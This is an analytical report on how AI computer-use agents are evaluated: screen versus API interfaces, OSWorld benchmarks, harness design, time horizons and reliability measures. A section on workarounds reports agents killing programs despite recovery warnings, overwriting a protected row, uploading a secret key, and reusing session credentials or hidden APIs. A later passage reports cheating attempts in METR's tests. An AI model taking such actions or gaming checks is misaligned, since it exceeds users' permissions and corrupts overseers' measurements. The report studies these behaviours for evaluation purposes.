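They then offered the same operations as functions and compared the two on a subset of each competition's validation tasks, using the same model and inputs. The measures differ between rows, but all run from 0 to 100.

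| Competition | Functions | Screen | Screen minus functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLNVerse | 83.9 | 85.2 | +1.3 |
| DialNav | 67.4 | 63.4 | −4.0 |
| OpenSUN3D | 26.7 | 28.1 | +1.4 |
| MeViSv2 | 95.8 | 94.6 | −1.2 |

When someone has already made sure that each operation exists in both forms, this agent is on average only about half a point more accurate with functions than through the screen.

Specialised models inside the software did part of the work whichever interface the agent used, which would tend to narrow the gap between the two scores even if screens are harder in general. In MeViSv2, the agent clicked on an object, and a separate model, SAM3, traced its outline and followed it through the video. In OpenSUN3D, two other models proposed the regions, and in DialNav another language model played the guide.

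The researchers also designed the screens themselves for this agent, with a handful of clearly labelled controls, which makes them much simpler than FreeCAD's menus. They don't report the number of tasks in each subset or any margin of error, so a difference of one or two points may be due to chance. The agent used Google's Gemini models, and Google gave the researchers a research grant for access to them.

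Aggarwal and Welleck also make a broader claim, that the strongest agents now perform about as well through screens as through APIs, or better. *Programming with Pixels*, which they cite, supports their claim that the gap has narrowed, but the last gap it measured was still 27.8 points. For parity itself, they rely on the company NeoCognition's claim about its own benchmark, ApprenticeBench, which it published on its blog in 2026. NeoCognition has an interest in how the benchmark is received, and Aggarwal and Welleck repeat none of its scores, task counts or model names.

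Results from Bechard and colleagues partly support the claim. For most of the models they tested, browser agents, which could also read pages as text, did about as well as terminal agents with access to the platform's whole API. Together with the four competitions, this suggests that a capable model does about equally well through either interface when both offer everything the task needs.

That parity breaks when the model handles the screen badly or the set of functions is incomplete. In the code editor, models from 2024 and 2025 scored about 30 points lower than the same models with file access. In Zhou and colleagues' study, missing functions shifted the results by about as much in the opposite direction. A report that screens beat APIs, or the reverse, is hard to interpret without knowing how well the model used the screen and how much the functions left out.

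### What each position gains and loses

The competition results most favor the deflationists, who said that clicking is just one more tool call. That claim looks more plausible if an agent scores nearly the same with `click(x, y)` as with a function named after the operation. The repaired commands also support their case, because 21 points came from ordinary code around the model.

The results somewhat weaken the deflationist's case on prediction. The deflationist's best reply challenged opponents to name two models that do equally well with prepared functions but differ in another way that the simple description misses. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come close. They were less than a point apart with prepared commands, but GPT-5.4 was ahead by 10 points, or 44 tasks, at the screen. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had identical overall scores with commands, but in Zoom GPT-5.4 passed 14 of the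 20 tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 3.

This does not refute the deflationist view. Because of the defective commands, all three models completed only about a quarter of the tasks, and scores that low and close together can hide real differences. The two companies' models also ran in different command-line harnesses. And a deflationist could reply that the longer description, a model that calls functions and reads images in a loop, already allows models to differ at reading images. To support that reply, they would have to measure image reading separately and show that it predicts the 10-point difference.

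The same models passed twice as many tasks by screen as with a real, published set of commands for the same software, and no one had to write anything for the screen agents. Defenders of general computer use can cite this result as evidence for their argument from coverage.

These results aren't evidence for a separate kind of skill. The screen's advantage shrank as missing commands were added, as we would expect if the difference were one of degree. On web tasks, the agent using commands still did far worse than the one using the screen even after the additions, but there were only 17 of these tasks and the two agents used different models. None of these experiments tests the defenders' strongest argument, that general computer use requires learning unfamiliar software during the task. Zhou and colleagues used well-known applications, and Aggarwal and Welleck gave their agent instructions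 for software they had built for it.

A model chose the steps on both sides of every comparison. If that is what defines agency, every system was an agent, whether it passed 24% of the tasks or 59%. But GPT-5.4 had two very different pass rates on the same 440 goals, so the ability to reach a goal must belong to the model together with its harness and interface. A score that leaves them out is incomplete.

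### Cost and speed

Agents take longer per attempt when they work through a screen. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 took an average of 7.6 minutes per task by screen and 4.2 by command line. Dividing the average time by the pass rate accounts for failed attempts by giving the total running time per completed task.

| Agent | Minutes per attempt | Minutes per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, screen | 7.6 | 12.9 |
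| GPT-5.4, command line | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, screen | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, command line | 3.5 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, screen | 5.8 | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, command line | 4.1 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.5, original commands | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.5, repaired commands | 2.7 | 3.9 |

By this measure, all three models tested both ways were faster using the screen than using the original commands, and the repaired commands were fastest. If anything, the figure understates how long the original commands take, because running the agent again won't help when the command it needs doesn't exist.

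Mixing the interfaces can also save steps. *CoAct-1* (Song and Dai, 2026) reports that an agent that can write code as well as click averaged 10.15 steps per task on OSWorld, compared with 15 for leading agents that only use the screen. Running a program may take longer than a click, so taking a third fewer steps may not save a third of the time.

The most careful measurements of speed come from *cua-speedrun*, which ran dozens of agent configurations on identical virtual machines. It compares screen agents only with one another. Even the entries labeled "direct API" work through screenshots, since the label refers to the model API. Its results still show that any ratio between the cost of screens and the cost of APIs would vary severalfold with the choice of model and task. On a set of 50 OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra at a high effort setting cost $0.71 per task, while Gemini 3.8 Flash got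 the same score in almost the same time for $0.11. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra needed about 15 minutes and $7.39 per task.

At low effort, GPT-6 Astra averaged 89.5 seconds per OSWorld task, only 12.7 of which were spent on processing by the desktop. When the researchers cut that processing time to a third of a second, the average rose to 99 seconds. Screenshots now arrived before the software had finished responding. For example, after opening a "Save As" dialog, the agent received a screenshot that didn't show it and had to request another nearly six seconds later.

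Lowering the reasoning effort didn't reliably save time either. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at low effort and 268 at medium, because at low effort it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as entering spreadsheet text through key combinations.

Sending several actions at once did save time. When the researchers restricted GPT-6 Astra to one action per response, its score stayed the same but its time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. A prepared function goes further by packing a whole sequence of actions into one call. An agent that creates the calendar event with one function call saves time mainly by avoiding the pauses between clicks, when the model looks at another screenshot and decides what to do.

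Running times leave out the work of writing the functions, though. The 2.7 minutes per task with repaired commands doesn't include going through 18 applications, finding what was missing, adding it and testing it against the scorer. A company can quickly recover the cost of that work for an operation it performs thousands of times a day, but may never recover it for a form that someone fills in twice a year, in which case the slower screen agent is cheaper.

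## What computer-use benchmarks measure

Most published scores for computer-use agents come from OSWorld, a benchmark that XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024, or from its successors. An agent that scores 80% on OSWorld may be good at operating software in general, or only at short tasks in a few well-known Linux programs. It may also have completed many of the benchmark's tasks by writing code instead of using the screen.

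### How an OSWorld task works

One OSWorld task asks the agent to fill every blank cell in the range B1:E30 of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. The evaluator starts an Ubuntu virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be reset after each run, with the spreadsheet already open in LibreOffice Calc. The instruction doesn't name the file, so the agent has to work out from the machine which file the user means. It writes short pieces of Python that move the mouse and press keys, and it gets back a screenshot or a text description of the controls.

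When the agent signals that it has finished, a scoring program written for that task checks whether the machine is in the right state. For the blank cells, that presumably means comparing the spreadsheet with a correct copy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed every task in the benchmark and points out that the agent's method doesn't affect the score, so an agent passes whether it copies the values down by hand, uses a formula or runs a script.

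OSWorld has 361 such tasks, excluding eight that need a Google account. About a third involve more than one application. About 8% are deliberately impossible, usually because the program lacks the requested feature, and the agent passes by reporting that the task can't be done. The median task needs six clicks, keystrokes or text entries, and only 5% need more than 50. One of the longest, at 104 steps, is to grade a set of multiple-choice exams and enter the marks in a spreadsheet.

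### From 12% to more than 80%

According to Zhu and Cai, the best agent in the original study completed about 12.2% of the tasks, while people completed 72.4%. OpenAI reported 38.1% in January 2025 for the model behind Operator. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026), a blog post on agents that work across interfaces, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 78.0% and GPT-5.5 had reached 78.7% by May 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 then reached 83.5%, and the highest scores are now above 85%.

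These scores don't all come from the same test. In July 2025, XLANG Lab changed most of OSWorld's instructions and scoring programs and renamed it OSWorld-Verified. On its *OSWorld* page, the lab asks people to compare new results with the updated ones. Epoch AI found that the lab had changed another 10% of the instructions since then. Some repairs were needed because websites had changed. XLANG Lab mentions a car-rental site that had started to show CAPTCHAs and a speed-test site that had dropped the file export a task relied on. Repairing a broken task makes it passable, so part of the rise in scores may come from the repairs.

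The human score comes from college students working on the original tasks, and Epoch AI suspects that some of them were learning programs such as the image editor GIMP as they went. An agent with 83.5% has scored higher than those students did on an earlier edition, but it may not be better than someone who uses the software every day.

The score also doesn't measure how long the agent takes. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) describes an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which its researchers thought should take an ordinary user less than 30 seconds.

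### How much of OSWorld needs a screen

Epoch AI judged that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. Some explicitly require one, such as a task to force-quit a frozen word processor from the command line. In another 30%, the agent can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and Python scripts. The blank-cell task belongs to this group, because the agent can fill the cells with a few lines of Python once it has found the file. Epoch AI also saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python packages for handling spreadsheets, even though its harness had given it no tool for running code.

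Scripts can't explain all of a high score, though. Suppose an agent passed every task in both groups, which together make up 45% of the benchmark. To score 83.5%, it would still need 38.5 percentage points from the other 55% of tasks, so it would have to pass 70% of the tasks in which Epoch AI thought the screen was hard to avoid.

That estimate depends on Epoch AI's 45%, which one researcher reached by inspecting the tasks and another checked on a sample. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* reports a more direct test, in which two coding agents ran inside the OSWorld machines with the same instructions and no added tools for controlling the screen. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 54.0% and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 scored 49.9%. Both completed somewhat more of the tasks than Epoch AI's estimate suggests, but GPT-5.5 still passed at least a quarter of the tasks as a screen agent that it failed as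 a command-line agent.

The post also gives audited scores of 71.8% and 68.5% for the coding agents. If those are right, the gap for GPT-5.5 could be as small as 7 points. But the post has no audited scores for the screen agents, whose scores might also rise after an audit, so the official scores are the fairer comparison.

Many tasks test how well the agent interprets the instruction. One asks it to align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, the centre and the left. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides several boxes form a single group. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers considered the task hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended answer, which was to align the text in the topmost box of each group. An agent that moved the boxes would fail even if it operated the program correctly. Epoch AI reasons that such ambiguity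 affects at most 28% of the tasks, since people passed the other 72%.

About 10% of the tasks have serious faults, which is a normal rate for an AI benchmark. These faults can make the scoring program reject good work or accept bad work. In one task, the user asks for rental cars "from the 10th to the 11th", and the agent passes only if it also sets both times to noon, which the user never mentioned. In another, the user complains that the cells in a spreadsheet are too big and asks to zoom out "a little bit", and the program accepts any smaller size, including an unreadable 10%. The scores of agents near the top of the leaderboard now differ by less than the fault rate. The difference between 78.0% and 78.7% is two or three tasks.

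### Longer tasks

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), many of them from the lab that built OSWorld, released a much harder version, *OSWorld 2.0*, in June 2026. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as the original ones. In one, the agent files a travel expense claim on an old reimbursement portal. It has to follow a PDF guide, match emailed receipts to bank charges, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email changes the claim during the task, and the evidence contains an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about before submitting.

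The original OSWorld counts each task as a pass or a fail. OSWorld 2.0 averages 27 checkpoints per task and uses two scores. Full completion is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average credit per task. This table shows the best configurations that Yuan and colleagues tested, with a limit of 500 steps. The last column is calculated from the two scores.

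| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per task | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | 42% |

The choice of score changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 finished more tasks than GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher when partial credit was counted. Full completion is the better measure for an expense claim, which the finance department will send back if one field is wrong. Partial credit is more informative for a long report that a person will finish anyway.

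Full completion is also a demanding measure. If a task had 27 independent, equally hard checkpoints, an agent would have to pass each one 94% of the time to finish the task one time in five. Real checkpoints aren't independent, since an agent that misreads the claim's dates may fail several at once.

OpenAI's figure of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra can't be compared with 20.6%, because it is a partial score on the benchmark's offline set, while 20.6% is the full completion rate on the whole benchmark. A model with a partial score of 72.6% could have fully completed anywhere from none to 72.6% of the tasks. The closest figure for Claude Opus 4.8 is its partial score of 54.8%, but the two models were scored on different sets of tasks, so the gap may partly reflect the tasks. Epoch AI charts only full completion for this benchmark. Yuan and colleagues want scores compared only within one numbered release,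 because any repair to the tasks or websites can change the scores.

Yuan and colleagues read through the runs and concluded that completion rates were low even though agents mostly knew how to click and code. The agents lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. In a purchase-order task, the manager posts new budget rules in a chat while the agent is filling in the form, and agents kept following the old rules. Less than 7% of each model's effort went to recovering from errors and repairing them.

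Some failures came from operating the interface. In a hotel-booking task, a pop-up that people close easily keeps moving, so the close button is somewhere else by the time the agent clicks. Of the tasks that people can finish in under half an hour, only 11% were also easy for the agents, so the time a task takes a person is, alone, a poor guide to how hard it will be for an agent.

OSWorld 2.0 comes closer than its predecessor to testing agentic capability, because most of its difficulty lies in responding to what happens during a task. It is also a less pure test of skill at operating a graphical interface than its name suggests.

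### Program state before pixels

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), which describes a harness built at Salesforce, raised the score on OSWorld 2.0 by having the agent look at the screen less. The main agent has no mouse or keyboard. It uses shell commands and Python to read and change files, application databases and other stored data, and it delegates some work to two specialist agents. One operates web pages, mostly through their underlying structure, and the other uses screenshots and clicks when no other method works. When the main agent declares the task finished, a separate checker inspects the saved result without seeing the main agent's account of what it did. In one run, the checker found that only 8 of 14 calendar events had been saved.

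Like Su, they argue that a screen shows only part of a program's state. If $f_{\text{render}}(s)$ is the screenshot of state $s$, two different states can look the same:

$$f_{\text{render}}(s) = f_{\text{render}}(s') \quad \text{with} \quad s \neq s'$$

For example, a spreadsheet cell that shows 1,240 may contain a typed number or a formula that adds up the column. If the user asked for a formula, a one-line Python query can check whether the cell contains one, which the screenshot doesn't show.

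A single screenshot may not show a cell's formula, but a screen agent can click on the cell and read the formula in the bar above the sheet. Yang and colleagues accept this and say that working through the screen usually takes more steps. So the limitation is mostly the extra steps and the added chances for error, except where the program never displays the relevant data.

With Claude Opus 4.8, StateAct completed 26.9% of the tasks, compared with the 20.6% that Yuan and colleagues reported for the same model using screenshots. The partial score rose from 54.8% to 61.6%, and the cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80. StateAct used its specialist for screenshots and clicks in only 28 of the 108 tasks. The cost saving is more convincing than the rise in completion, which amounts to about seven tasks, because Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs.

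Tests with parts of the harness removed or changed suggest where the gain came from:

| Version | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| Without the final checker | 23.1% | 57.5% |
| Without help in managing a long history | 21.3% | 58.7% |
| Mouse and keyboard given to the main agent, screen specialist blocked | 18.5% | 51.3% |
| Shell only | 15.7% | 45.9% |

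Giving the main agent direct control of the screen hurt performance more than removing the checker or the help with a long history. Yang and colleagues treat the last row, the shell-only version, as evidence that code alone isn't enough, since its partial score is well below the plain screenshot agent's 54.8%. But the shell-only version also had no checker and no specialists, and their absence may have lowered its score as much as the missing screen did. Testing StateAct with only the screen specialist removed would settle the question.

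In another experiment, the researchers replaced Claude Opus 4.8 as StateAct's screen specialist with a small model of their own that is much worse at operating a screen. Alone on OSWorld-Verified, the small model had a partial score of 66.9%, compared with 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. As the specialist inside StateAct, it got 81.1%, compared with 81.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. An agent with good access to code can apparently do well on OSWorld-Verified with mediocre screen skills.

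On OSWorld 2.0, the same replacement reduced the partial score from 61.6% to 43.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to harder visual work. If the specialist took part in only 28 tasks, this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because those tasks would have had to lose an average of 71 points out of 100. Perhaps the main agent called on the weaker specialist more often, or the two runs differed in other ways. Screen skill probably matters more on OSWorld 2.0 than on OSWorld-Verified, but the experiment shows only roughly how much more.

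StateAct raised the pass rate on OSWorld-Verified only slightly, from 77.3% for the plain agent to 78.4%. Yuan and colleagues cite 83.5% for the same model on the same benchmark, six points above the plain agent's score here. Differences between evaluators' set-ups can evidently affect the score more than StateAct did.

### Workarounds: invalid or resourceful?

Agents also bypass the graphical interface even when they weren't built to. The official agents for OSWorld 2.0 typically get only mouse and keyboard actions, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), but they can still open the desktop's terminal. About a quarter of the actions that Yuan and colleagues counted were terminal commands, almost as many as clicks. They classified 78% of GPT-5.5's work as operations on code, APIs or files. For Claude Opus 4.7, these operations made up about 37% of the work, and use of the graphical interface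 made up the same share.

If an agent passes a task by filling blank spreadsheet cells with Python, the run doesn't show whether it could have filled them in LibreOffice. Anyone measuring how well agents operate a screen should discount such runs. This matters for software without files or functions that a script can reach, such as an old booking system behind a remote desktop window, where an agent with a high OSWorld score could still do badly.

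The opposite view is that an agentic test should reward workarounds. The user wanted the cells filled and didn't ask for any particular method. Using a script because it is quicker is a good choice, and a competent colleague might do the same. Product trends also favour this view. Bonacci, DuPont and Wendt (2026), in *Computer-Use 2.0*, say that computer use is becoming one tool inside coding agents and other general agents. Some benchmarks now mix interfaces deliberately. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has 114 long tasks that combine the desktop with the command line, code and browsers. Agents' Last Exam gives agents both graphical and terminal interfaces, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026).

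Both views are right about the blank cells, because they concern different claims. The pass is good evidence that the agent can get the job done on a machine with Python, but no evidence that it can operate a graphical interface. The views conflict when the workaround does something the user might not have allowed.

Yuan and colleagues looked for such behaviour in 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and report that the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of them. The largest category is changes to the system's settings, nearly all by Claude Opus 4.7, followed by forcing applications to quit. Only three categories look like cheating to reach the goal: changing an application's internal data, calling hidden APIs, and reusing the credentials of a logged-in session. At most 28 of the 216 runs, or 13%, had any of these.

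Some of the examples would still worry a user. When LibreOffice showed an unexpected prompt, one agent repeatedly killed the program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. The scoring program caught that error, but it can miss damage outside the requested result. For example, one agent successfully uploaded a project to GitLab along with a secret key that someone had left in one of the project's files. Yuan and colleagues run separate checks for such side effects on some tasks.

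Researchers disagree about when a resourceful workaround becomes unsafe. Yuan and colleagues list reading an application's internal database among unsafe behaviours. Yang and colleagues built StateAct to look for such databases, and they credit this for its success on Yuan and colleagues' benchmark. Whether such a workaround is acceptable depends on what the user has permitted. An employee who asks an agent to tidy a calendar on their own laptop may not mind if it edits the calendar's file, but a bank would mind if an agent changed a customer's balance in the database because the transfer form was slow.

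Yuan and colleagues record these cases sensibly when they study particular difficulties, such as the moving pop-up. They label a difficulty "handled" if the agent meets it and gets past it by a method consistent with the task. If the agent takes a shortcut and never meets the difficulty, they label it "untested", even if the agent earned the points. The score is still valid, but it isn't evidence that the agent can click a moving button.

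### Specialist and unfamiliar software

The best argument for a distinct capability was that general computer use requires working out how to use unfamiliar software during the task. OSWorld provides little evidence on this because its tasks use a small set of popular programs, such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP, whose manuals and forums have been online for years. An agent could score 85% because it learns new programs quickly, or because it already knows these programs well, even if it would struggle with others.

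OSWorld 2.0 includes FreeCAD for mechanical design, KiCad for circuit boards, MuseScore for sheet music and 3D Slicer for medical images. The researchers built their own copies of email, banking and government websites, so the exact layouts should have been new to the models, although an imitation of Gmail will be mostly familiar to anyone who knows the original.

The agents did poorly in some of the specialist programs. In a FreeCAD task, they read the dimensions from an engineering drawing and built a bracket that looked right but had the wrong geometry. In a presentation task, the user wanted a Morph transition, which animates the change from one slide to the next. Both agents imitated the effect without using the Morph feature. GPT-5.5 produced a series of rendered pictures, and Claude Opus 4.7 ended up with approximate picture objects after a long search through the menus.

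In 22 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, the agent has to follow a tutorial or imitate earlier work, which is the closest the benchmark comes to testing learning during a task. StateAct completed three of them (about 14%), half its overall rate, and GPT-5.5 completed two. These results are weak evidence that agents are worse at learning a procedure than at other work, because the group is small and some of the tutorials are videos. Current agents extract a handful of still frames from a video, so an agent may fail because it can't see how fast a transition runs, even though it could have learned the same steps from text.

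Each specialist program appears in only one to three tasks, too few to estimate a success rate. Cua, a company that makes tools for computer-use agents, says that the best frontier agent completes 6 of the 25 expert KiCad tasks in Cua-Bench, the company's own test of a problem that its products address. Even if the tasks were a random sample of expert work in KiCad, 25 are so few that the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 45%.

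Even the top of that range would be far below the agents' scores on OSWorld-Verified. But expert work in KiCad requires knowledge of circuits as well as of the program, and an engineer new to KiCad might also fail on the first day. To find out whether an agent lacks computer-use skill or knowledge of electronics, an evaluator could give it a beginner's task in KiCad and an electronics problem that needs no special software. Computer use would be the weakness if the agent solved the problem but couldn't place a component in KiCad, and electronics would be the weakness if it placed the component but got the circuit wrong.

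## How evaluators should define and measure agentic capability

An agent that fails a KiCad task may have a weak model, a harness that throws away screenshots too early, an account that can't save files, or no knowledge of circuits. It scores zero in every case, so an evaluator has to choose beforehand which of these the test should measure and hold the others fixed.

### Model, agent or deployed system

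*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that people evaluate. The model interprets, reasons and selects actions. The agent is the model plus its memory, tools and the loop that runs it. The deployed system is a set of agents plus their operators and the organisation around them. The same division applies to office work. Claude Opus 4.8 is a model, and StateAct running on it is an agent. A finance department that gives this agent an employee's login, a spending limit and a manager to approve large payments has a deployed system.

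A benchmark can rank agents reliably without ranking their underlying models reliably. Hardy and colleagues estimated both kinds of reliability for nine benchmarks, on a scale where 1 means the ranking would stay the same on new tasks and, for models, in new harnesses. The estimates ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and harness, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for models alone. If a model suits one harness unusually well, that is useful information for a company buying the pair but noise for someone comparing models.

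Evaluators also need to separate ability from access. A difference in results between two models with the same harness and permissions reflects ability, while a difference between two runs of one model with different permissions reflects access. The ERPNext connector's missing delete function, for example, was a limit on access.

Other writers use these words differently. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) present the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which helps organisations list what could go wrong with an agent. They define "capabilities" as the actions a system can autonomously execute with the tools and resources available to it, and "affordances" as the properties of the surroundings that make actions possible. They count the system's components and design as affordances, including its tools, its access controls and even its language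 model.

The framework's "capability" therefore includes access, which the definition used here leaves out. Suppose a company gives an agent a payment card and the agent buys the wrong thing every time. Under the framework, the agent has gained the capability "Business Transactions", although by the definition used here it has gained access and shown very little capability. Another entry, "Official Communication", covers publishing on an organisation's behalf without human oversight, so a company can create that capability by removing an approval step.

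This usage suits a list of risks, since an agent with a payment card is a risk even if it is clumsy. It suits measurement less well, because a system either has an item on the list or lacks it. Evaluators can still use the list to record what an agent is allowed to do. "Computer Use", "Other Programmatic Interfaces" and "Code Execution" are separate entries, and a test report should state which were switched on.

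### Why counting steps misleads

The number of steps an agent can complete in sequence is a flawed measure of agentic capability, because the number a task requires depends on the interface. Suppose an agent can file the same expense claim with five function calls or with fifty clicks, and each step succeeds 98% of the time. It finishes with probability $0.98^5$, about 90%, through the functions and $0.98^{50}$, about 36%, through the screen, even though the claim, the model and the error rate per step are the same.

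The 36% and the number of steps in successful runs both reflect how finely somebody divided the work. A developer could wrap every ten clicks in a function and turn the fifty steps back into five. Evaluators who overlook this might conclude from the 36% alone that the agent can't cope with long tasks, or from the step count that the clicking agent is ten times as agentic.

The calculation assumes that a click is as likely to work as a function call, that errors are independent and that one error ruins the task. The last assumption can be relaxed with the formula given earlier for an agent that notices some of its failures and tries again:

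| Share of errors the agent notices and repairs | Five calls | Fifty clicks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 36% |
| Half | 95% | 60% |
| Four in five | 98% | 82% |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 90% |

If two agents make errors at the same rate per step, one that repairs nine in ten of its errors will finish a task of fifty clicks about as often as one that repairs none will finish a task of five API calls. Over long sequences, the ability to recover from errors can therefore matter more than the number of steps.

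Real agents do recover from errors. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used a language model to search the logs of 1,634 runs for specific behaviours. On two of the three benchmarks they examined, one on scientific programming and one on reproducing published research, agents made at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they completed the task. Runs in which the agent fixed an error were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. This is a correlation, and errors may just be easier to fix on easier tasks.

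The assumption that steps fail independently is doubtful too. An agent that completely misunderstands 2% of expense forms and fills in all the others perfectly would have a 98% success rate both per step and per task, whether the forms take five steps or five hundred.

### Time horizons

The research organisation METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled human needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how many steps the agent takes or how long it runs.

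According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. With $t$ for the human time and $h$ for the agent's horizon, the curve has the form

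$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The slope $\beta$ determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR's average value is about 0.6, so doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

The slope also determines how much the horizon shrinks when the required success rate rises above 50%. With $\beta = 0.6$, the horizon for 80% success is about a fifth as long, which agrees with the ratio reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). If the same curve held up to 99% success, the horizon would be about 200 times shorter, so a 12-hour horizon would fall to less than four minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

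Human time is a better common scale than steps, because an expense claim that takes a person half an hour is a half-hour task whether the agent uses five calls or fifty clicks. METR says its agents often take fewer actions than people do because they can write code in a single action. Human time depends on the tools the person had, so anyone comparing interfaces should time people once per task and use that figure for every interface.

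METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) found time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for software, mathematics contests and science questions. Horizons for computer use, as measured by OSWorld and the web benchmark WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind.

One suggested explanation for the short horizons on OSWorld was poor tooling. OSWorld traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But WebArena's agents got the page's structure as text and had similarly short horizons, so inaccurate clicking can't have been the whole problem. METR's estimate for OSWorld is also rough, because METR had only overall scores and had to use the slope from its software tasks.

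Scores have risen a lot since then, but the gap may not have closed. The same borrowed slope gives a very rough horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 if we assume every task has the median length. Epoch AI puts the median human time for OSWorld tasks at about 112 seconds, which, with a score of 83.5%, implies a horizon of about 12 minutes. On OSWorld 2.0, a median of 1.6 hours and a full completion rate of 20.6% imply about 20 minutes. METR's estimate for software tasks was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. The calculation could easily be wrong by a factor of several, and OSWorld 2.0 requires an agent to pass every checkpoint, which lowers its figure. Still, high OSWorld scores are compatible with a large remaining gap because the original tasks are so short.

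### Where time horizons stop working

METR's tasks have become too easy for the best models. In January 2026, it expanded its set to 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Only five tasks in the set take 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) noted in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

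How an evaluation scores cheating can matter more than which tasks it uses. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. In this test, the choice of whether to reward a workaround, which also arises when an agent fills spreadsheet cells with Python, changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

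A time horizon also means little unless tasks that take people longer are harder for models. METR found that they were in software and competitive programming. But the length of a video barely predicted whether models could answer questions about it, and the price of a freelance coding job didn't predict success. The low success rate on OSWorld 2.0's shorter tasks suggests that human time may not predict difficulty well for screen work. Evaluators should publish results for individual tasks and show that success falls as human time rises before they quote a "screen horizon".

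METR also acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI to argue that horizons for real research work are far shorter than the benchmark suggests. He is a commentator criticising forecasts, and use inside two companies is not a controlled test, but his objection applies whenever someone reads a horizon as a measure of whole jobs.

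### Reliability over repeated runs

An average success rate doesn't show how consistently an agent completes a given task, which a user would care about. Suppose two agents each score 50% on ten tasks. The first always completes the same five tasks and always fails the rest, while the second has a 50% chance of completing any task on each run. The first agent will complete five of the ten tasks three times in a row, but the second has only a one-in-eight chance of completing any given task three times in a row.

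Evaluators can report this difference with a measure written pass^k, the probability that $k$ independent runs of a task all succeed. Ali and colleagues propose estimating it from the share of successful runs $\hat{p}_\tau$ on each task $\tau$:

$$\text{pass}^k_\tau \approx \hat{p}_\tau^{\,k}$$

The evaluator has to raise each task's success rate to the power $k$ before averaging across tasks. The two agents above have the same overall average, so averaging first would hide the difference between them.

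Real agents fall between these extremes. According to METR's tracker, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts would have all given the same result on only about 3% of tasks. So most of GPT-5's failures probably happened because it couldn't do some part of the task, not because of unlucky slips. This is more evidence against simply multiplying success rates per step.

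A handful of runs doesn't establish high reliability. If an agent succeeds five times out of five, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate, which Ali and colleagues recommend, has a lower bound of 57%. The agent would need 73 successes in a row to raise that bound to 95%. Few evaluators can run every task that many times, but a company that plans to let an agent pay invoices can do it for that task.

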